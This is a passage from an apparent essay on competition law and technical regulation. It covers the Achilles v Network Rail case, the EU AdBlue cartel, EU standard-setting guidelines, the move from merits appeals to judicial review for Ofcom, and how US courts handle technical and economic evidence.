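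| A single forum helps the whole industry learn from accidents | Rival auditors can join the forum |

Several facts weakened Network Rail's case. Its witnesses imagined as many as twenty competing auditors, but the Tribunal expected only Achilles to enter. RISQS mostly checked suppliers' management systems, and Network Rail inspected machinery operators' depots and work sites itself. Competing auditors already worked in construction and in Norway's oil and gas industry. When Network Rail refused Achilles by letter in 2018, it wrote about saving money and avoiding duplication but did not mention safety.

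The cost of recognising another scheme did not justify the rule either. Network Rail estimated this cost at about £430,000 to £630,000 a year, but much of the estimate assumed that Network Rail would have to use the second scheme for its own purchasing, which Achilles had not asked for. The Tribunal thought one extra employee would be enough, at £65,000 to £85,000 a year plus minor technology costs. The business open to competition was worth about £1.8 million, so a price cut of less than 5 per cent would save enough to cover the salary.

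The Tribunal said that it did not lightly disagree with the officials responsible for railway safety, who gained nothing commercially from the rule. Its reasoning is persuasive on most points but less so on monitoring. Achilles' own safety expert conceded that the risk would rise if the extra supervision was poorly funded, designed or run. One of Network Rail's safety managers, citing his accident book, pointed out that suppliers do not always follow agreed rules. Network Rail would be legally responsible if the monitoring failed. The Tribunal partly allowed for this concern by suggesting that limiting the number of auditors might be justified if many wanted to enter.

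The Tribunal also found that the rule would be an abuse of a dominant position, although Network Rail did not profit from it. The parties had assumed for that trial that Network Rail was dominant, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2021) records that the question of whether it was in fact dominant was later put on hold.

Network Rail appealed and lost in March 2020. It contested whether competition law applied, how the rule affected the market, and whether the rule qualified for an exemption, but not the finding on safety (Henderson and Asplin, 2020, *Network Rail Infrastructure Limited v Achilles Information Limited*). The blog Competition Intelligence (2020) predicted that the judgment would embolden challenges to public bodies' procurement procedures, but the judgment helps such challengers less than this suggests,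 because Achilles had accepted that Network Rail could require its own direct contractors to use RISQS. The rule was unlawful only where it dictated other companies' choice of auditor.

The remedy left Network Rail in charge of safety. It had to accept audits equivalent to those of RISQS, but could set reasonable and proportionate conditions "objectively justified by the need to ensure safety on the railway network", provided it published them. Under an order the parties agreed in March 2022 (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited*, 2022), Network Rail paid £3,874,077 in damages and £500,000 towards Achilles' costs. The damages were single rather than treble, but the total was still substantial for a rule that had brought Network Rail no profit.

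### An agreement not to do better than the law

IACS set a minimum and left its members free to exceed it. In July 2021 the European Commission punished car makers for agreeing not to exceed a minimum. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had met regularly to discuss a system that sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

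From 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, how far a car could travel between refills, and how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each company could therefore be confident that its rivals would not sell a car that cleaned its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission held that this limited technical development and was a restriction by object. Volkswagen and BMW paid fines totalling €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All of them admitted taking part and settled.

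The AdBlue decision was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets, and the Commission reduced the fines by a fifth for that reason. It also told the companies that it had been acceptable to standardise the neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. A common filler neck lets drivers refill at any pump and does not stop a manufacturer from fitting a bigger tank.

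The saw makers in *SD3 v. Black & Decker* were accused of something similar, an agreement not to adopt a safer blade, but no American court decided whether they had made it. In the emissions decision, the car makers had limited how well their cars protected the public, so their agreement could hardly be called a safety measure. The decision leaves open the harder case of an agreement that itself protects people, such as one to limit cars' top speed. Such an agreement would still restrict technical competition, and the makers would have to show that it was not a restriction by object before they could rely on *Wouters*.

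### The 2023 guidelines

The Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning agreements between actual or potential competitors, explain how it applies Article 101 to standards. It adopted the current version in June 2023. A standard will normally fall outside the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- Any competitor in the affected markets can take part in developing the standard.
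- The procedure is transparent, so that outsiders can follow the work.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Anyone who wants to use it can do so on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The last condition matters most when a standard depends on patents. Participants must disclose patents that the standard might need and promise to license them on those terms, so that no patent holder can demand excessive royalties once the industry has adopted the standard. The condition would have been relevant to a rule requiring the patented saw brake.

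Meeting all four conditions gives a standard-setter a safe harbour. If it fails one, the standard is not necessarily unlawful, but the standard-setter has to assess the actual effects on competition. The 2023 version is more flexible about participation than the previous one. A smaller group may develop a standard if, for example, the work would otherwise be impossible, or if the restriction is temporary and everyone can take part in the main stages. The group can reduce the risk by consulting the people it leaves out.

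Safety schemes will often fail the third condition, because a voluntary safety rule may not protect anyone. IACS's charter obliged members to comply with its technical resolutions unless it allowed them to make a reservation. Network Rail's rule was compulsory for anyone who needed access to the track. Such bodies have to defend their schemes on the basis of their effects, under *Wouters* or Article 101(3). A legislature can solve the problem by making the standard compulsory itself, so that the obligation comes from the law and not from an agreement between competitors. Standards that public authorities prepare in the exercise of public powers also fall outside the guidelines, in line with *SELEX*.

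Some conduct falls outside the safe harbour whatever procedure was followed. The guidelines treat it as a restriction by object if manufacturers set a standard and press others not to sell products that fail it, or if established firms collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard, which is close to what the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*. A certifier can run into the same difficulty without a conspiracy. In a Dutch case from 1997, *SCK and FNK*, the EU's lower court held that a private certification scheme for crane hire could not justify a ban on hiring uncertified cranes when the scheme did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems. Achilles relied on that ruling against Network Rail, which replied that the Dutch scheme had been part of a price-fixing arrangement.

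The guidelines also have a safe harbour for sustainability standards, such as an agreement to use less packaging. Participants may bind themselves to a standard, provided that they do not force it on others and remain free to apply a higher one. The second condition excludes agreements like the car makers'. Participants must also keep the process open, avoid exchanging unnecessary commercial information, and give outsiders access to the result. In addition, either their combined market share must not exceed 20 per cent or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The Commission's examples of sustainability goals include cutting pollution and upholding human rights but not product safety, so a safety body could not be sure of qualifying. The guidelines bind only the Commission, and a court hearing a claim like Achilles' could take a different view.

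## Ofcom: appeals on the merits against a telecoms regulator

Achilles could sue Network Rail under competition law because running a railway is an economic activity. A company that objects to a decision by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, instead appeals against the decision itself. It claims that Ofcom made a mistake, not that Ofcom broke competition law, and Ofcom pays no damages if it loses. But the appeals go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which also heard Achilles' case, and many depend on the same kind of economic questions, such as which products compete.

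Until 2017 the Tribunal could ask whether Ofcom's decision was right. Parliament then limited the Tribunal to the narrower questions of judicial review, after ministers argued that appeals were making Ofcom slow and timid.

### Merits appeals and judicial review

The Communications Act 2003 let companies appeal to the Tribunal against most of Ofcom's telecoms decisions, and required the Tribunal to decide "on the merits". Parliament was implementing a 2002 EU directive, which required an independent appeal body that had appropriate expertise and took the merits into account. The losing side could appeal from the Tribunal to the Court of Appeal only on a point of law.

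Judicial review is narrower than a merits appeal, because the decision stands unless it was unlawful, irrational or unfairly made. Suppose Ofcom caps the price of a telephone line at £10 a month because it estimates that the line costs £9 to run, and the company produces evidence that the true cost is £11. In a merits appeal, the Tribunal can find that £11 is correct and that the cap cannot stand. In a judicial review, the cap stands if Ofcom consulted properly and a reasonable regulator could have estimated £9.

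The extra scrutiny takes time. *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013), a consultation paper from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, compared the two kinds of case between 2008 and 2012.

| | Merits appeal | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was the decision wrong? | Was it unlawful, irrational or unfairly made? |
| Evidence | The Tribunal finds the facts and may hear new evidence | The court does not normally reassess the facts |
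| Average length of case | 10.9 months | 4.0 months |
| Average hearing at the Tribunal | 6 days | 1.5 days |

The difference in length arises partly because many of the judicial reviews concerned mergers, where companies want a quick answer.

Even a merits appeal did not reopen Ofcom's whole decision. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *British Telecommunications plc v Office of Communications* (2017) sets out the rules that had developed by then. The company had to identify specific errors and prove them. The Tribunal owed Ofcom no deference on facts, but it would not overturn a judgement merely because it would have made a different one. It would also uphold a decision despite a proven error if the decision could stand on another ground. In 2008 the judge Robin Jacob had said that the law could not require a "duplicate regulatory body waiting in the wings".

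### Who hears the appeals

The Tribunal normally sits in panels of three, chaired by a judge or senior lawyer. The other two members usually come from economics, accountancy or business. In the 2017 case, Mr Justice Snowden sat with John Cubbin, a professor of economics, and Clive Elphick, who had a business background.

This mix lets the Tribunal test expert evidence in a way that most courts cannot. When two economists disagree about how many customers would leave after a price rise, a judge without training in economics may have to choose the more convincing witness. An economist on the panel can ask how each witness built the estimate. The members also hear similar disputes repeatedly, and a single tribunal serves the whole country. In *Credit Suisse*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court feared that non-expert juries in dozens of courts would reach different answers.

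Price controls need even more work, because a regulator sets them using detailed models of a company's costs. The 2003 Act therefore required the Tribunal to refer disputes over the design of a price control to the competition authority. This was the Competition Commission until 2014 and then the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has its own economists and accountants.

The Tribunal's expertise is in markets, not engineering, so a tribunal deciding whether a boiler valve was safe would need different members. The government left safety regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive out of its 2013 review because it considered their decisions distinct from those of economic regulators.

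### The dispute over 08 numbers

British companies use telephone numbers beginning with 08 for sales and helplines. When someone rings one of these numbers from a mobile phone, the mobile company charges the caller and pays a termination charge to the network that connects the call. In 2009 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, announced new termination charges that would rise with the price the mobile company charged its callers. For 080 numbers, BT would pay the mobile company if the call was free to the caller. Four mobile networks objected and asked Ofcom to decide.

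Ofcom expected callers to gain, because mobile companies would have a reason to charge less for 08 calls. It also thought BT would pass on some of its extra income to the businesses that used the numbers. But the mobile companies might recover their losses by raising other prices, which economists call a waterbed effect. Nobody could measure any of these effects well. Ofcom called its judgement "finely balanced", and in 2010 it rejected the new charges because BT could not show that consumers would benefit overall.

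The Tribunal heard more economic evidence and agreed that the effect on consumers was uncertain, but it ruled for BT. It reasoned that a regulator faced with such uncertainty can either forbid a change until someone proves it beneficial or allow it until someone shows it to be harmful. The Tribunal chose to allow the change, partly because BT's contracts let it vary its charges and partly because new ways of pricing are a form of competition. The Court of Appeal restored Ofcom's decision in 2012, holding that it was for the regulator to weigh these factors.

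In *British Telecommunications Plc v Telefónica O2 UK Ltd and Others* (2014), the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Tribunal. Lord Sumption held that the EU rules left companies free to agree their own terms unless there was a positive reason to intervene. He described rejecting charges because they might do harm, with no reason to think that they would, as "an extreme form of the precautionary principle". He also held that the Court of Appeal should not have disturbed the Tribunal's view of how the ban would affect competition, because this was an economic judgement by an expert body that had heard the evidence.

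Ofcom lost even though the Tribunal agreed with it about the evidence. They disagreed about what to do when the evidence was inconclusive, which is a legal and political question as much as an economic one. The Court of Appeal had a reasonable argument that Parliament had given that choice to Ofcom, but the argument failed because the directives favoured leaving companies alone.

Lord Sumption accepted one limit that would matter to a safety regulator. He agreed with Ofcom that it should be able to block a change that would probably be harmless but would be catastrophic if it went wrong, because the risk itself would damage consumers' interests. He added that Ofcom could intervene later if the new charges did serious harm. Intervening later is sensible for telephone charges, which a regulator can reverse, but it is a poor answer to an accident that kills people.

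### Unlit fibre

The second dispute concerned leased lines, the dedicated high-capacity connections that link offices, mobile phone masts and telephone exchanges. Optical fibre carries data only when equipment at each end "lights" it with a signal. BT's rivals had been buying the fibre and the equipment together. In April 2016 Ofcom ordered BT to let them lease unlit, or "dark", fibre and attach their own equipment. Ofcom also required price cuts, because it had found BT's prices well above cost and its service unacceptably poor.

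Ofcom could impose such duties only where BT had significant market power, which means much the same as dominance, so it first had to define the market. Under the usual test, a substitute belongs in the same market as a product if the product's only seller would lose money by raising its price by 5 or 10 per cent, because too many customers would switch to the substitute.

In 2013 Ofcom treated lines of up to one gigabit per second as one market and faster lines as another. In 2016 it combined them, and as a result about 762 very fast circuits on the edge of central London were regulated for the first time. But its new map also freed about 30,597 slower circuits in the centre of London from regulation.

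Three companies appealed. BT and CityFibre, which was building its own fibre networks, opposed the dark fibre duty altogether. TalkTalk, an internet provider that wanted to lease the fibre, thought Ofcom had set the price too high. The Tribunal sent the pricing questions to the CMA, which agreed with TalkTalk. Ofcom had started from the price of BT's complete service and subtracted the costs BT would avoid, but subtracted too little for business rates, a tax on property.

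The Tribunal then spent 16 days hearing evidence on market definition. It examined BT's board papers and marketing material, a survey of customers, and data on prices and the cost of switching. In July 2017 it unanimously found three errors:

- Ofcom should not have put lines of all speeds in one market.
- It should not have treated the whole country outside London and Hull as one geographic market.
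- It had drawn the boundary between BT's competitive core network and the lines serving customers in the wrong place.

The full judgment followed in November. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's summary of *British Telecommunications v Office of Communications* (2017), the panel did not think it could define the markets itself, so it sent the question back to Ofcom.

During the appeal it emerged that BT had given Ofcom an important piece of incorrect information for the review, and that Ofcom had relied on it heavily. BT corrected the record with new evidence. Ofcom did not object, but argued that its decision was right either way. The merits appeal allowed a better-informed decision, but it also let BT benefit from correcting its own mistake after Ofcom had finished.

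BT had been due to launch the dark fibre product in October 2017. In November, ISPreview's *BT Dark Fibre Ruling Forces Ofcom to Revoke Business Connectivity Changes* (2017) reported that, because of the ruling, Ofcom was withdrawing the 2016 measures and would re-examine them.

After losing, Ofcom still supported dark fibre, and it used its emergency powers to regulate BT in the meantime. The Tribunal refused to consider whether that was fair, and the law firm Bristows explained in *The difficulties of pursuing action against a sectoral regulator* that BT would need to bring a separate judicial review.

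In 2019 Ofcom again required BT to lease dark fibre, but only between telephone exchanges that had no rival network nearby. The new duty was much narrower than the original and came about two years after the original was due to start. The narrower scope answered the Tribunal's criticism that Ofcom had ignored differences between places, though it could also be a retreat.

### The government's case for change

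By 2013 the government thought companies were appealing too often. Its consultation paper reported that they had appealed against about one in eight of some 160 Ofcom decisions between 2008 and 2012. They challenged important decisions far more often, bringing seven appeals over telecoms price controls in a period when Ofcom made nine such decisions. No one appealed against the rail regulator's economic decisions in those years.

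The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills attributed the difference partly to incentives. If a price control rested on ten assumptions, five too generous to the company and five too harsh, a telecoms company could appeal against the harsh five and keep the generous ones. In the rail and water industries, the Competition Commission would reconsider the whole decision, so the company could end up worse off.

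Losing an appeal also cost little. The Tribunal ordered one side to pay the other's costs in five of the 30 telecoms appeals where it could have done so. The government estimated that all regulatory and competition appeals cost £21.8 million a year, of which businesses paid £16.9 million. By comparison, ISPreview's *BT Stall Ofcom Dark Fibre and 2016 Business Connectivity Review Changes* (2017) put the leased-line market alone at £2 billion.

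Telecoms appeals took an average of 10.1 months in Britain, compared with 7.5 in Paris and 23.5 in Brussels, so they were not unusually slow by European standards. But a further appeal to the higher courts added about a year, and some cases were very large. One dispute over pay television involved 41 witnesses and more than 35,000 pages of submissions and evidence.

Using figures from the consultation, the economics consultancy Oxera counted seven successful and 28 failed appeals against British regulators and competition authorities from 2008 to 2012. On those figures, four in five appeals delayed a decision that survived, and the rest corrected one. The count covers all the authorities, not just Ofcom, and companies tend to appeal only against decisions they think they can overturn, so it does not measure how often regulators are wrong.

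The government also claimed that appeals could make regulators "overly risk-averse". It reported that some regulators had argued this strongly, and that other people thought Ofcom had become reluctant to make major decisions in favour of competition. It did not name a decision that Ofcom had abandoned or softened, and it admitted that many other things affect a regulator's behaviour. The regulators also had an interest in the answer, because they had to defend the appeals.

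The government's examples concern delay instead. An appeal over the price of access to BT's local lines held up the next price control by a year. The government's press release, *Streamlined appeals system to support growth*, blamed litigation for much of the delay to the sale of a band of radio spectrum, which Ofcom finally awarded in 2013. But that example does little to support the proposed reform, because the auction was already subject only to judicial review, the lighter form of review the government wanted to introduce. T-Mobile and O2 had tried to bring a merits appeal, but the courts ruled that they could not.

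### The objections

The government proposed making judicial review the normal standard for appeals against economic regulators, or requiring companies to prove one of a short list of serious errors. In the spectrum case, companies had already argued that judicial review was too weak to satisfy EU law. Companies also told the government that they brought so much new material to appeals because they often couldn't tell which evidence mattered until the regulator had published its decision. The government found no evidence that anyone was deliberately withholding material.

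Oxera's *Appeals on merits* (2013) argued that a regulator's uncorrected errors could harm others besides the companies directly wronged. In *Streamlining the Competition and Regulatory Appeals Framework* (2013), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what its policies cost business, approved the department's estimates but told it to find out whether reducing the scrutiny of regulators would cost businesses money.

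In its *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals Response* (2013), the Competition Appeal Tribunal welcomed a plan to let more High Court judges sit on its panels, but disagreed with other proposals and had "serious underlying concerns". Like the regulators, it was defending its own powers.

The consultation paper itself contains one of the better arguments against judicial review. A regulator that expects a court to check its procedure may put more effort into writing long explanations that will survive a challenge and less into getting the answer right. A merits tribunal can also uphold a sound decision despite a procedural fault, whereas a judicial review might force the regulator to start again.

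Australia's experience gave the government some support. Australia had introduced limited merits review for energy prices, and a later study found that customers were paying more as a result, mainly because neither the regulator nor the appeal tribunal had paid enough attention to consumers. When a company chooses which errors to raise on appeal, nobody may look for the errors in its favour.

### Judicial review since 2017

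Parliament changed the standard for telecoms appeals in the *Digital Economy Act 2017*. A new section of the Communications Act, *Disposal of appeals under section 192*, requires the Tribunal to apply the same principles as a court conducting a judicial review. The Tribunal can dismiss the appeal, or cancel all or part of the decision and tell Ofcom to reconsider. The CMA still handles price-control questions, but it must have regard to the same principles. The new rule took effect on 31 July 2017, five days after the Tribunal's ruling on dark fibre. The government did not impose judicial review on every economic regulator, and companies fined for breaking competition law can still appeal on the merits.

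The difference between an appeal on the merits and judicial review may be smaller than it looks. In the spectrum case, the Court of Appeal thought judicial review was flexible enough to take the account of the merits that the EU directive required. Parliament seems to have recognised this flexibility in 2021, when it passed a stricter rule for Ofcom's decisions on network security. Under that rule, in effect since October 2022, the Tribunal must apply judicial review principles "without taking any special account of the merits". Parliament would hardly have needed the rule if ordinary judicial review already ignored the merits.

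The Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Sky UK Limited v Office of Communications* (2024) shows how the new standard can work. Sky disputed Ofcom's view that its pay television service was an "electronic communications service", a legal category that brings extra duties towards customers. The Tribunal found that Ofcom had left out a step in its analysis, but it worked through that step itself using undisputed facts, concluded that Ofcom had reached the right answer and let the decision stand. This avoided the pointless restart that critics of judicial review had predicted, and was possible partly because the Tribunal's members understood the subject. The appeal still ran from 2022 to September 2024, so the new standard does not guarantee a quick result.

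Companies have continued to appeal. In 2022 the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected CityFibre's challenge to Ofcom's decision not to block discounts offered by Openreach, BT's network division. In *Mr David Henry v Office of Communications* (2025), it dealt with a dispute over local television licences. Nobody seems to have published a count of appeals since 2017 to compare with the government's earlier figures, and a few cases cannot show whether appeals have become rarer, shorter or less successful.

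Legal costs may influence a regulator as much as the standard of review does. In January 2018 the Tribunal ordered Ofcom to pay half of most of BT's costs in the dark fibre case. Ofcom appealed, and according to the case-law site Casemine, the Court of Appeal (2018) faulted the Tribunal for not properly considering earlier cases that protect public bodies when they act reasonably.

In *Competition and Markets Authority v Flynn Pharma* (2022), the UK Supreme Court accepted that routine costs orders could have a chilling effect on a public body but refused to assume that they always would. It left the Tribunal to judge whether this risk was real in its own field, and the Tribunal could go on ordering the CMA to pay costs when the CMA lost a competition case.

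There is little evidence that merits appeals deterred Ofcom from regulating before the reform. Companies appealed against most of its telecoms price controls, and it kept imposing them. It ordered BT to lease dark fibre although BT was almost certain to appeal, and it tried again after losing the appeal. Ofcom had public funding and paid no damages, so an appeal threatened it much less than a treble-damages suit threatens a private standards body. There is better evidence that appeals delayed decisions and sometimes narrowed them.

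Ofcom's conduct since 2017 cannot settle the matter either. If merits appeals had made Ofcom timid, it should have become bolder once they ended. But in those years it was trying to persuade BT's rivals to build their own fibre networks, which gave it a separate reason to be cautious about forcing BT to share its network cheaply. A fair test would compare Ofcom's proposals before and after the change with those of a regulator whose appeal rules stayed the same, but no such study appears to exist.

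## How American judges handle technical evidence

The United States has no equivalent of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, where an economist may sit beside the judge. Federal district judges, who also handle drug prosecutions and contract disputes, hear most antitrust cases, and juries decide many of the private ones. In *Credit Suisse*, the U.S. Supreme Court feared that such courts would make serious mistakes, but it cited no measured error rate. Two researchers later tried to estimate how often courts err on economic evidence.

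### Appeals as a sign of error

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, collected 714 published rulings on antitrust claims from 1996 to 2006, 641 by district judges and 73 by the Federal Trade Commission's in-house judges. They called a case complex if the ruling contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression", "econometrics" or "expert report". They treated an appeal as a sign that the judge had probably made a mistake, because appeals cost money and parties who hired economists should notice when a judge misunderstands the economics.

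They also recorded which judges had already taken a two-and-a-half-week basic economics course at George Mason University, where Wright taught. The course's instructors had included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Critics called such courses junkets that taught judges a free-market version of economics.

| Rulings | Number | Share that a party appealed | Share of those appeals that ended in reversal |
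|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| By judges who had taken the course | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| By other judges | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

Some of these gaps reflect differences in the types of case. Mergers, for example, produce more economic evidence and more appeals than other disputes. After Baye and Wright controlled for the type of claim, the plaintiff, the court's region and the year, complex rulings drew about 11 more appeals per hundred than simple ones, down from 24 before these controls. In simple cases, judges who had taken the course drew about 11 fewer appeals per hundred, though this estimate was only weakly significant. In complex cases, the course made no detectable difference.

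Baye and Wright concluded that some antitrust cases are too complicated for generalist judges. Their results fit that conclusion but do not establish it. Parties spend more on experts and appeal more readily when more money is at stake, so the stakes could explain part of the gap in appeal rates. An appeal may also concern a purely legal point rather than the judge's grasp of the economics. Judges who chose to spend two and a half weeks studying economics may have been more careful to begin with. Baye and Wright acknowledged all of these problems.

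The reversal figures imply that reviewers overturned 31 of the 222 complex rulings, about one in seven, and 24 of the 492 simple ones, about one in twenty. Judges therefore seem to have more trouble with complex evidence, but most of their complex rulings survived. These figures leave out mistakes that the losing party accepted or settled, and the appeal judges who reviewed the district courts were generalists too.

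The study gives little guidance on whether specialist judges would do better. Decisions by judges who had written more antitrust opinions were not appealed noticeably less often, and Baye and Wright inferred that specialised courts would help less than advanced training or court-appointed experts. But most judges in the sample had written few or no such opinions, so hardly any had the experience of a specialist tribunal. The study also covers economics, not engineering or medicine. The closest comparison it cites is a 2001 study of patent cases by Kimberly Moore, who found no difference in reversal rates between judges with and without technical backgrounds.

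### Deference to federal agencies

In an antitrust suit, the judge or jury decides the facts afresh. Each side hires experts, who may run new tests and face cross-examination by the other side's lawyers. When a firm challenges a federal agency's rule in court, the judges usually rely on the evidence the agency collected and hear no witnesses.

The leading case on scientific judgements is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (O'Connor, 1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume, when they considered a new reactor's environmental effects, that long-lived waste would release no radiation once buried. It admitted that this was uncertain, but it had deliberately overestimated other risks. All eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption without deciding whether it was correct. Ballotpedia's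 *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* quotes O'Connor's opinion for the court, which said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

Even when judges defer to an agency's technical judgment, the agency must explain its decision. In 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled against a car-safety agency that had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency thought drivers would detach the belts, but it had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. The justices could notice this omission without knowing how well airbags work.

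In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on more than scientific predictions. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court faulted the Board for not fully studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 because the lower court had not shown the Board "substantial" deference and had misread the environmental statute.

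Columbia Law School (2025) argued that the majority went beyond *Baltimore Gas* by extending deference to nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental study, including its scope. Three justices agreed only with the result. Both rulings concerned a statute that requires agencies to study environmental harm but does not stop them from causing it, so courts may review a binding safety rule more closely.

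From 1984, under the *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use their independent judgement, though they may still consult the agency's interpretation. The Court also noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of an agency's policymaking and fact-finding.

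Interpreting a statute sometimes means answering a scientific question. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan pointed to a law on biological medicines that covers any "protein". She thought the Food and Drug Administration should decide when a chain of amino acids counts as one. The majority replied that Congress can still give an agency such choices, for example by letting it regulate as it finds "appropriate" or "reasonable". A technical agency's freedom to decide these questions therefore depends heavily on how Congress words its powers.

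### One saw limit in two courts

In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, proposed that a table saw should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that stands in for a finger and moves towards the blade at one metre per second. Suppose a private standards body adopts this limit, or the Commission makes it a binding rule, and a company whose best saw cuts to 6 millimetres goes to court.

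| | Antitrust suit against the private body | Review of the Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A district judge, often with a jury | Three appeals judges |
| Evidence | Anything relevant, including tests run after the vote | What the Commission had before it |
| Question about the limit | Did it harm competition, and would 6 millimetres have given buyers the same benefit? | Could a reasonable Commission have chosen 3.5 millimetres on this evidence? |
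| Question about the law | Did the committee's conduct unreasonably restrain trade? | What does Congress require before the Commission may regulate? |
| If the company wins | Treble damages, or actual damages if the body qualifies for protection under the 2004 Act | The Commission has to think again |

In the antitrust suit, a hand surgeon might testify that a 6-millimetre cut severs tendons, while the company's engineer testifies that the probe behaves nothing like a real finger. If the standards body defended its limit as a benefit to buyers, the jury would have to decide which expert to believe. But the company would first have to prove harm to competition, so the jury might never reach that question. Evidence that a rival had manipulated the committee, as in *Hydrolevel*, could also matter far more than the surgeon's testimony.

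The Commission would not have to prove that 3.5 millimetres was better than 4, but it could still lose on the statute, which requires it to choose the "least burdensome" rule that adequately reduces the risk. After *Loper Bright*, the judges would decide for themselves what those words mean. If they read them as requiring the Commission to test every weaker limit first, they could strike down the rule even if nobody disputed the injury data.

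Long before *Loper Bright*, a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos products in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to protect people. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. A technical choice made by an agency has more protection than one judged in an antitrust trial, but a demanding statute can remove much of that protection.

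### Screening and appointing experts

One way courts make up for what judges do not know is to keep out unreliable experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if the method behind it is reliable. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. The Court later extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other experts.

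Screening expert evidence can decide an antitrust case. In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000), boat builders had won more than $133 million, after trebling, from an engine maker. An appeals court overturned the verdict because their economist's model did not account for events that could explain the engine maker's success. Screening only removes bad methods, so it does not help a jury choose between two competent experts who disagree. Challenges to expert evidence can also fail. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel refused to exclude expert opinions that Google had challenged in private suits over its advertising business.

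Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert, but no judge did so in any of Baye and Wright's 714 cases. One reason is that a jury may treat the court's expert as the final word. The method can work well on a scientific question that many cases share. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. In 1998 they reported finding no good evidence that the implants caused connective tissue diseases.

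A judge cannot hand over the decision itself to an outside expert. In late 1997 the judge in an early dispute between the government and Microsoft appointed a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, to hear evidence and propose answers to the main technical and legal questions. Microsoft objected, and an appeals court revoked the appointment the following June, partly because those questions were for the judge to decide.

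### The Microsoft committee

Technical committees avoid this difficulty because they start work after a court has decided who broke the law, or after the parties have settled, and they check whether a company is obeying an order. They therefore cannot help a judge decide whether a safety standard was justified.

The best-known example of court-appointed technical experts comes from the later and larger Microsoft case, in which the courts found that the company had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. Under a 2002 settlement, Microsoft had to disclose the technology that rivals' servers needed to work with Windows computers. On the government's recommendation, the court appointed three software experts to monitor compliance. They could read source code, interview employees and test new versions of Windows before release.

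*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of documenting Microsoft's technology in the earlier Microsoft case. Microsoft had not kept proper records, and some of the engineers who understood the technology had left. It expected to write the documentation in nine months, but the work took years. The technical committee in that case and its staff grew to 40 people by 2006, and Microsoft's documentation staff grew from 10 to 800 by late 2008.

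The committee turned the settlement's general wording into deadlines. Microsoft had seven days to deal with a high-priority fault in the documents and 17 days for a medium-priority one. It closed hundreds of faults under this system. The committee sometimes wrote the text itself when Microsoft's drafts fell short. The judge twice extended the main part of the order, which had been due to end in 2007 and expired in 2011.

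Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success, and the judge's court regarded it as the "lynchpin" of the remedy. Their account warrants some caution because the contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which compete with Google and would gain from a powerful committee there. Much of it also relies on an article co-written by Ron Schnell, the Microsoft committee's former general manager. There is good evidence that the committee found faults and got them fixed, but it does not show that the documents brought Windows more competition. Windows still ran on the great majority of personal computers when the order expired.

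### Google's search data

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he issued his final judgment in December. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lost Two Antitrust Cases, But Stock Rose 65%*, he thought competition from AI chatbots had changed the market too much for a break-up. Unlike an agency, he made this prediction about technology as a generalist judge weighing evidence from opposing parties.

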